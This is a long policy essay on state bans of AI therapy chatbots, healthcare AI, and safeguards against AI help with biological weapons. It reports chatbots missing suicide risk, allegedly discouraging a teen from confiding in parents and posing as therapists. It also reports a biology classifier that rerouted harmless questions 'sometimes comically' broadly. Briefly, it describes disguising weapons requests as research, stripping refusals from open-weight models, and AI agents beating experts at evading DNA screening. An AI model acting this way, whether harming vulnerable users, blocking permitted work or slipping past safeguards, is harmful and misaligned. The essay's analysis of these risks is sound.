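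Stronger enforcement of existing law seems more useful than a ban. A 2026 US executive order directs the Department of Justice to prioritize cybercrime that involves AI, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The order can't create a new crime, but it can move investigators and prosecutors onto these cases. Utilities can also make attacks harder, whether or not AI is involved. Dragos recommends strong authentication, secure remote access, and monitoring inside the control network because attackers may get past the outer defences.

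Banning operators from using AI to control infrastructure would remove one weakness that attackers could exploit, because an intruder could manipulate an AI system that can open valves. But a ban on all AI at utilities would also remove the AI tools that detect intruders. The EU's draft guidelines and Montana's Act both exempt AI used only for cybersecurity from their infrastructure rules, and a ban would need the same exemption.

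## Illinois's ban on AI therapy and the cost of banning AI in healthcare

Experts in the 2024 survey objected that a ban on AI in healthcare would deprive patients of its benefits. American states have so far tried such bans mainly in talking therapy, a small part of healthcare. Therapists need a licence, so a state already has an authority that decides who may practise and punishes those who practise without one.

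### What Illinois forbids

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (*Public Act 104-0054*) took effect on 1 August 2025. It forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois unless the person conducting it is licensed, and it expressly covers therapy by AI over the internet.

The professional may use AI for office work such as scheduling and billing. They may also use it to keep therapy notes, look for trends in anonymised data and find services to refer a client to. If they use AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the client must first receive a written explanation and consent to that use. Accepting a general terms-of-use agreement doesn't count as consent.

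In Illinois, a therapist may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Such conversations include offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. It may not detect emotions or mental states, even if the therapist checks the result. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work, by contrast, exempts medical uses.

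For example, a therapist may use software to write up Tuesday's session and send a reminder about the next one, but is not allowed to have a chatbot talk the client through a panic attack on Thursday night.

The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate any suspected violation. After a hearing, it can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. That is a lot for a therapist in private practice, but trivial for a large AI company unless the Department counts every user or conversation as a separate violation. The Act doesn't say whether it may do so.

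Parts of the Act are loosely drafted. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and "improve" could cover a meditation app. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy, but it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as "materials". The definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so psychiatrists may be unsure which limits apply to them.

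### Nevada and the laws of 2026

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) took effect a month before the Illinois law and focuses more on what companies claim. A company may not state or imply that its AI can provide professional mental health care, or call the AI a therapist, counsellor or psychiatrist. It also may not offer AI "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

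Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont followed with their own laws in 2026. The Colorado and Tennessee laws are narrower than bans, although *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) counts all five states, along with Illinois and Nevada, as having one. Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* restricts how therapists use AI and what companies claim about it, but doesn't forbid a company to offer a chatbot that discusses depression without such claims. Tennessee's law covers only claims, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a guide published by the maker of a wellbeing app.

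The table compares four of the seven laws with Utah's, which allows mental health chatbots and regulates them.

| State | What companies may not do | What therapists may not do | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Offer therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Let AI talk with clients therapeutically or detect emotions | Licensing department, up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada | Claim that AI gives professional care, or offer AI specifically programmed to give it | Use AI directly in a patient's care | Health division can sue companies for up to $15,000 per violation, and licensing boards can discipline therapists |
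| Colorado | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or is equivalent to a licensed therapist | Let AI talk with clients therapeutically unless the therapist takes part live | Therapists face professional discipline |
| Vermont | Offer mental health services that no professional provides | Use AI without reviewing and approving the services | Attorney general and private lawsuits |
| Utah | Sell users' health information or target advertising from what they type | No limits specific to therapists | Consumer protection division, up to $2,500 per violation |

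Maine's law treats offering AI therapy without a licensed professional as an unfair trade practice, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Rhode Island's law largely copies Illinois's. Sources disagree about whether it is in force. Moen gives 22 June 2026 as the start date, while Becker's Behavioral Health gives 1 January 2027.

Legislators in the later states fixed some problems in the Illinois law. Illinois does not exempt research, so a university there that recruits members of the public to test a therapy chatbot may be breaking the law. Colorado and Vermont both exempt studies that an ethics board oversees. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) also lets professionals prescribe or recommend software that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised.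 A state advisory council must recommend any further legislation by 15 January 2027.

Colorado exempts wellness tools, such as breathing exercises and mood tracking, if they don't diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly disclose that they can't replace clinical care. It puts the same conditions on products that the FDA has authorised for behavioural health, which makes little sense because a product authorised to treat depression can't meet the condition that it not treat mental disorders.

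### States that chose disclosure and safety duties

In Utah, a mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after a week without use and whenever the user asks. A company also has a legal defence if it keeps proper records and a safety policy. Manatt's *AI Use in Mental Health* lists some of the requirements for this defence, such as involving a licensed therapist in development and putting users' safety ahead of engagement. Unlike Illinois, which treats careful and reckless products alike, Utah therefore rewards companies for making careful ones.

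Quartz reports that New York lets chatbots operate if they detect when a user is heading towards self-harm and direct the user to crisis help. Twelve laws in eleven states now impose similar duties on companion chatbots, according to Moen. California's law, SB 243, also requires operators to report how they handle these conversations, according to StateScoop.

California nearly adopted stricter limits on AI therapy. SB 903 would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for using AI in formal care, according to Ibarra's *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026). The bill passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026.

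Newsom thought the restrictions were too broad. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected, for example, that a professional would have had to approve routine screening results directly. A clinic that gives every new patient a depression questionnaire could have let AI add up the scores, but a clinician would have had to interpret each one.

California's governor did sign SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots used by children. The law requires independent safety audits and allows a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, to sue, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

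### The harms that prompted the laws

Supporters of the Illinois bill compared AI therapy to quackery. In a statement from the Illinois House Democrats (2025), Representative Barbara Hernandez said that someone who pretended to be a doctor and diagnosed stomach pain would face serious consequences, and that mental health patients deserved the same protection. Vermont's legislators listed suicide among the harms they wanted to prevent. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis of the vetoed bill, blames widely available AI combined with an overburdened mental health system.

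In an early case, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, withdrew Tessa, its chatbot for patients, in 2023 after it gave users advice on losing weight. Wells (2023) reported in NPR's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* that Tessa had recommended a daily calorie deficit to a woman who had recovered from an eating disorder. Tessa's designers had written its answers in advance, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI.

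The best-known deaths involved other kinds of chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother's lawsuit alleged that one character presented itself as a licensed psychotherapist. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in 2025. His parents' complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

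Researchers have tested how often chatbots fail people in crisis, which lawsuits can't show. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave chatbots messages containing signs of a crisis. In one, the user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges. Some chatbots, including one sold for therapy, offered sympathy and then answered the question about bridges, missing a suicide risk that a therapist would have noticed.

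In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. ChatGPT and Claude never directly answered the questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous and always answered the safest ones. The chatbots didn't reliably distinguish between the levels of risk in the middle. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, so the results are better evidence of what legislators were reacting to in 2025 than of how chatbots behave now.

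### Evidence that a therapy chatbot can help

The strongest early evidence for a therapy chatbot comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built on a generative model and trained with conversations written by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

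After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale among Therabot users and by 2.6 points among people on the waiting list. The groups differed by about 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for eating disorder symptoms, depending on when the researchers took the measurements. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.85 means that the average Therabot user improved more than about 80% of those on the waiting list.

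These effects are large, but they come from a comparison with a waiting list. People on the list knew they were getting nothing, whereas Therabot users may have felt better partly because they expected to or because somebody was paying attention to them. The trial can't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist or better than an ordinary chatbot. It followed people for only eight weeks and excluded those with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the people legislators worry about most.

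Staff also read Therabot's conversations and intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer. A company with a million users would need a very large staff to provide the same supervision.

Even so, a waiting list is the right comparison for someone who would otherwise get no treatment, which is common in an overburdened system. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, argues that Nevada's law could prematurely deny residents a new form of safe and effective treatment. A single eight-week trial is not enough evidence to call the treatment safe and effective. But the worry about timing is fair, because a ban with no expiry date and no exemption for research makes it harder to find out whether it is.

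Colorado and Vermont would allow a trial like this one under their research exemptions, if an ethics board oversaw it. Outside a study, a therapist might want to offer Therabot to clients and read the conversations afterwards, as the Dartmouth staff did. Illinois forbids therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Colorado allows it only if the therapist joins the conversation live, and its law specifies that a later review doesn't count, so using the AI would probably save the therapist little time. Vermont, by contrast, lets professionals use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law if they review and approve the services.

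### Apps that left, and apps that changed their description

Slingshot AI, which makes the therapy app Ash, stopped serving users in Illinois. According to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday, people who downloaded the app there got a message urging them to write to their legislators. The company complained that the law had banned apps like Ash but not the unregulated chatbots it was meant to control.

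Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed available in Illinois. Its makers at first avoided the word "therapist", but adopted it after users started using it in reviews, so that the app would show up in searches. After the bans, they dropped the medical language again and called the panda a "chatbot for self care". One of Earkick's founders told a reporter that much about the Illinois law was still "very muddy".

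Earkick's change of wording was a form of displacement. A rule about what companies claim is easy to enforce because an inspector can read an advertisement or an app store listing without seeing anyone's private conversations. It also prevents harm, since a person who believes they are talking to a qualified therapist may put off seeing one. But a company can comply by editing its description and may still give users the same advice.

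Neither Illinois nor Nevada appears to have announced a fine under its law by early December 2026. The lack of fines could mean that companies obeyed, that nobody complained or that the authorities had other priorities. Nevada's health division also has to sue to collect a penalty, which is a lot of work for $15,000.

States without such a law have been at least as active in enforcement. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) describes state attorneys general using existing advertising, privacy and professional licensing laws against AI products. Texas and Pennsylvania have both pursued chatbot companies this way, according to Quartz. Pennsylvania sued over Character.AI characters that posed as psychiatrists. In *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026), Ruttenberg calls for every state to do the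 same. If a licensing law already forbids chatbots from posing as psychiatrists, a new ban on doing so mainly makes the rule clearer.

### The chatbots people already use

Most people who want to talk to an AI about their problems can ask a general-purpose chatbot the same questions they would ask a therapy app. McBain, Bozick and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, which would be about 5.4 million people nationally. The share was 22% among those aged 18 to 21. Nearly all who had asked called the advice helpful, though this doesn't show that it was good.

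OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was roughly 1.2 million people a week, far more than any therapy app reaches.

Nevada's law probably doesn't apply to these conversations, because nobody "specifically programmed" ChatGPT to be a therapist and OpenAI doesn't advertise it as one. Illinois's wording is broader, and the Department could argue that a chatbot which talks someone through a panic attack is providing a service to improve their mental health. OpenAI could answer that it offers a general tool and that the user chose the subject. If the Department enforced the broader reading, suppliers would have to make their chatbots detect distress and then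 refuse to discuss it, which could harm someone in a crisis.

Suppose a student in Chicago used Ash every night and lost access when the company withdrew. She could find a therapist, talk to friends or do without. She could also open ChatGPT, which is free and already on her phone. If she did, the ban would have moved her from a product designed for therapy to a general-purpose chatbot, although the chatbot may have a more capable model and a larger safety team.

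No study appears to have measured which of these happens most often, or whether the laws have changed how many people are harmed. Researchers could compare therapy appointments, calls to crisis lines and suicide attempts before and after the laws, in states with and without them. That would take years, because suicide is rare enough that a small change in one state is hard to distinguish from chance.

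States can address this problem better by requiring chatbots to recognise a crisis and refer the user to help than by banning AI therapy. Such requirements apply to the companion chatbots that people in distress already use, and a tester can check compliance by posing as a suicidal user. States could extend the requirements to every widely used chatbot. The requirements would still not cover models that people run on their own computers, but few people in distress are likely to set one up.

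### What a ban on all medical AI would lose

A ban on AI throughout healthcare would do much more harm than a ban on AI therapy, as a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (*The Lancet*). About 106,000 women had mammograms (breast X-rays). For half of them, two radiologists normally read each image, as is standard in Sweden. For the other half, AI scored the images for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas.

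In one trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. For every 1,000 women whose cancer was found at screening or before the next one, that means 67 more caught at screening. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, which is valuable because radiologists are scarce.

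Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. These cancers are often aggressive, and finding them earlier is a main purpose of screening. Some of the extra cancers that AI helped find might never have harmed the woman, and detecting those would raise the detection rate without saving lives. Although the trial doesn't show that AI saved lives, it does show that hospitals can screen with fewer readings and no apparent loss of safety, which a ban on AI in healthcare would prevent them from doing.

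A ban on AI in healthcare would not help the teenager talking to ChatGPT at night, who isn't in a hospital or anyone's patient. The risks within healthcare also have little in common. A chatbot may encourage a delusion, a dosing program may misplace a decimal point, and a screening tool may miss a tumour. Each harm could be prevented by different people, and the benefits at stake differ too. A rule for the whole sector forbids harmless uses along with dangerous ones, even within one hospital, as with the chatbot that booked appointments and sorted patients by urgency.

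### Narrower bans in healthcare

Legislators have had more success with bans on particular decisions. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another qualified professional may do that, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

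AI denials of insurance claims are a good target for a ban. The state already licenses insurers and can demand their files, and patients know when a claim is denied and have a reason to complain. Insurers can still use AI to approve claims, so patients keep the benefit of quick approvals. Anthropic's policy makes a similar exception for decisions wholly favourable to the person concerned.

A law that requires a doctor to make the decision is weak if the doctor signs whatever the software suggests. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an automated system to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The system was fairly simple software, and a doctor was formally responsible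 for every denial. Such a law would change little in a company like this unless inspectors also checked how long the doctors took and how often they disagreed with the system.

California's AB 1979, which Newsom signed in September 2026, applies a similar principle to treatment. It bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licensed clinicians, and it requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' independent judgement. The radiologists in the Swedish trial could have worked under such a rule, because they made the final decisions.

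But clinicians also need to be able to disagree with the software without risking their jobs. Newsom vetoed AB 2575, a companion bill that would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding the software. According to Nonalgorithmic, he objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have had to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. A medical board could have ruled on them instead. Without such protection, a nurse who thinks the software is wrong has good reason to keep quiet, even though the law requires her to use her own judgement.

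## Chemical and biological weapons: bans against people who intend harm

Therapists and insurers mostly want to obey the law, and the state can easily find them. Someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon is already committing one of the most serious crimes, and is doing it in secret.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbid states from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw them for private groups too. In the United States, a person who develops a biological weapon can go to prison for life. The same law covers attempting or conspiring to do so, and knowingly helping a foreign state or an organisation to get one.

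Both treaties ban activities based on their purpose. A state may grow a pathogen to make a vaccine but not to attack people, although the two activities can look much the same from outside. Only the chemical treaty has an inspectorate to investigate what an activity is for.

### What a ban on using AI adds

As with attacks on infrastructure, a separate offence of using AI would deter few people, because these laws apply whatever tools the weapon-maker uses.

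A ban is more useful to AI suppliers than to prosecutors. A prosecutor has to prove what a suspect intended, but a supplier can refuse a suspicious request without proof, because the customer loses only a service. A rule against weapons work also gives suppliers grounds to monitor conversations, close accounts and report what they find to the authorities.

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have helped to develop biological weapons. The company said that nobody in the industry had published evidence of such misuse before (Zimmermann, 2026, *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons*). In one case, Claude's safeguards blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry, spread more easily and evade the immune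 system (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). In *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude*, Barmann (2026) describes research on a mosquito-borne virus, apparently the same case, and attributes it to a foreign military laboratory.

Anthropic could not tell whether the research had a legitimate purpose, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026). It may have had one, since a secret weapons programme would have little reason to write a grant application, and scientists sometimes alter viruses to learn how to fight them. The evidence was enough for a supplier to withhold its help, though not for a court to convict anyone.

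The physician Céline Gounder points out in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that the law has no guardrails against such use. A less careful supplier could have answered the same questions. The scientists could also have switched to another model, and a military laboratory has its own experts.

### How a hosted supplier applies the ban

A supplier first has to judge how dangerous a model's help could be. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons.

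Anthropic then decides how strictly to guard the model. It sells its most capable model in two versions that differ only in their safeguards: Claude Fable for everyone and Claude Mythos for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that classifiers check users' requests to Fable and its answers. If a classifier detects a restricted biology task, a less capable model answers instead. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. This leaves a record to search if a suspicious pattern emerges later.

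The classifier detects the subject of a request much more reliably than its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. A skilled attacker can exploit this by making weapons work look like ordinary research. Anthropic therefore restricts whole subjects, including virology, toxicology and molecular design, for everyone it has not vetted. The ban on a purpose has in effect become a capability restriction, because honest virologists who have not been vetted also get the weaker model.

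Vetting lets a developer take a user's purpose into account. Organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme, which Anthropic had recently expanded when it published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Verification should work well against an impostor with no laboratory, but it is less reliable against a state, which can present a real institute with real scientists and a plausible vaccine project. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably still have offensive chemical or biological programmes.

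### What honest researchers lose

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology so that it would not have to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the classifiers. Programmers got the new model sooner as a result, but biologists could not use it for most questions in their field.

Attackers are so rare that even an accurate classifier mostly flags harmless questions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million biology questions include ten from attackers, and that a classifier catches nine of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would reroute about 10,000 harmless questions to stop nine dangerous ones. That could still be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to an epidemic and the people asking harmless questions only got somewhat worse answers.

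Anthropic's classifiers caught far more than they needed to. The company reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never ask about biology. Mowshowitz called the range of rerouted biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. The restrictions also prompted a backlash from AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

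On 7 August the company released a revised classifier that rerouted about 85% fewer biology requests in its tests. Patients could now ask Fable about their lab results, and students could ask about cells. Professional biologists gained much less because the subjects they work on stayed restricted. According to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, biologists and chemists would be limited to its Opus models while the company set up access to Mythos with the US government.

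The loss is smaller than it would be under an outright ban, since Opus is a strong model and vetted researchers can get more access. But the researchers who most need an exemption may be the least able to get one. A large drug company has staff to fill in the forms, whereas a doctoral student at a small university may give up.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

This effort is worthwhile only if AI really helps people who want to make weapons. The largest public experiment on this question in a physical laboratory found that AI gave beginners little help, though it tested models from 2025.

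*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without that protection.

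Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They used harmless materials to work on five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to choose. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference. More participants with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% versus 55.3%), but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

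The result offers limited reassurance because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of participants would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress and found that, for 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Combining the data from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may thus have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, and the best guess is a modest benefit.

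The effect may have been small partly because laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. The models also often gave wrong answers on the task that involved analysing genetic sequences, and beginners had no way to notice.

The trial may overstate what novices could do alone, since it gave them an equipped laboratory and supplies, and split the work into separate, simplified tasks. It may also understate the danger, most importantly because the models tested are now more than a year old. Participants also could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, and had no particular reason to persist when an experiment failed.

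### Newer models and harder judgements

AI helps much more when the work takes place on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices did eight sets of computer-based tasks, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask better questions and check the answers.

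Models can now also do some of this work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three computer tasks that combined biology with programming, and every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three. In a further experiment, a laboratory robot successfully followed instructions written by one of the models. If robots take over more of the manual work, the lack of practical skills that held back the novices will be a weaker barrier.

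Anthropic's assessments became less reassuring during 2026. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 had reached the lower threshold, CB-1, but not the higher one, CB-2, and said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1. In November, it decided that Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, still had not reached CB-2.

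These judgements don't contradict the trial, because CB-1 concerns people with a basic technical background and the models are a year newer. As a precaution, Anthropic also treats a model as dangerous before anyone has shown that it is.

Anthropic had people use Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on difficult research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. According to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data but overestimated how original its ideas were.

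Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what test result would have changed it. He doubts that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability, since someone could find a way around the models' current weaknesses. Another difficulty is that Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the earlier Mythos 5.1, finds that Anthropic depends on evaluations that take a lot of human work. The latest automated test of the higher threshold that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026. Independent testing would make the judgements more convincing, because Anthropic designs the tests and interprets the results, and a CB-2 finding could make its model harder to sell.

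### Why open-weight models escape the ban

Classifiers and vetting work only while the model stays on its supplier's computers. The developer of an open-weight model can neither see how people use it nor recall it, and users can remove its built-in refusals. The only remaining restriction is the licence, which won't deter someone building a biological weapon.

Before releasing its open-weight model Beam, the company Reflection tested whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model already available. Participants wrote plans for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and assessors checked the plans against 14 indicators. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help.

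This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The report mentions the small number of participants and one large outlier, and a trial too small to detect a difference can't show that there is none. The trial also covered only one pathogen and involved no laboratory work. It was still worth doing, since a company learns more from a small trial before release than from none.

Comparing a new model with those already available is reasonable for a single release, because an attacker can download the older one. But the comparison can mislead over several releases. If each model is only slightly more helpful to an attacker than the last, every one passes, even though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first.

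### How much time a hosted-only ban buys

Suppliers can keep the most dangerous abilities behind their classifiers only until open-weight models catch up, which they usually do within months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent estimate, based on when a publicly available proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

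Other comparisons give longer lags. Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a lag of six to seven months in hacking and related skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in that field at four to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private figure may be more accurate.

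These estimates suggest that a ban enforced only by hosted suppliers can delay wide access to an ability by roughly three to ten months. None of them is specific to biology, where the lag could be shorter or longer.

Anthropic, for example, launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology blocked for unvetted users. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 148 days later, on 4 November, and Raschka's figures imply that Kimi then had a higher overall score than Fable 5. If Kimi's biology is as good as its overall score, the knowledge that Anthropic withheld was available for download within five months. But overall scores depend heavily on skills such as programming, and nobody appears to have published a test that settles whether Kimi is as good at biology.

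The cost of hardware only slightly delays an attacker working alone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer hardware match the leading ones within a year.

A delay of a few months is useful if developers use it to test what the hosted model can do and warn others before an open-weight equivalent appears, or if governments use it to tighten controls on laboratory supplies. But a new law usually takes years, so most of the preparation has to start before the dangerous model exists. The delay also does not hinder a state that can train its own model.

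### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of a model during training. This capability restriction, unlike a classifier, stays with the model when someone downloads it. To protect against CBRN risks, more experts in the 2024 survey had confidence in such restrictions than in a use ban.

The main early evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), for which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on tests of that subject but equally well on unrelated tests. They were also more than ten times as resistant to later training on the missing material as models protected by other methods.

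The protection has an important gap, because a filtered model could still use the missing information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The models were also tiny by current standards. A much larger model might infer some of what is missing from ordinary biology, which developers can't remove without making the model useless to doctors.

Moonshot tried filtering on a leading model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but for hacking rather than biology. It left material about cyberattacks out of the model's training, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model was still much better at hacking than the one it replaced.

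Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. Most of the knowledge an attacker needs is also needed to write and repair software, so Moonshot could not remove it without ruining its product. The most dangerous knowledge about pathogens is contained in a smaller, more specialised body of text. But biology and chemistry overlap with medicine, and a model trained without virology can't help design a vaccine.

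Developers of hosted models can use the same approach. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz attributes that model's relative weakness on biological threats partly to Anthropic's decision to avoid relevant training. This weakness makes Opus a safer substitute when Fable's classifier reroutes a question. Developers could sensibly leave such knowledge out of the models they give to everyone and keep it in hosted models for vetted scientists. Training two models costs more than training one, so few developers are likely to do this unless customers demand it or the law requires it.

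### Checking orders for DNA

Making a weapon takes materials as well as knowledge. Many ways of producing a virus require custom DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer used Claude, a downloaded model or a textbook.

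Screening DNA orders is also much easier to enforce than a ban on AI use. There are far fewer DNA suppliers than AI users, they need physical premises and equipment, and an inspector can send them test orders. Honest customers lose little, since most orders don't involve dangerous organisms and a legitimate laboratory can explain those that do.

But screening does nothing about chemical weapons or about someone who already has a pathogen. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on site, so a law would also have to cover sales of those machines. AI may also weaken screening. One of the three tasks in *ABC-Bench* was to get past screening, and the agents outperformed the median expert on that task too. Screening companies will have to keep improving their software, and AI can help them do it.

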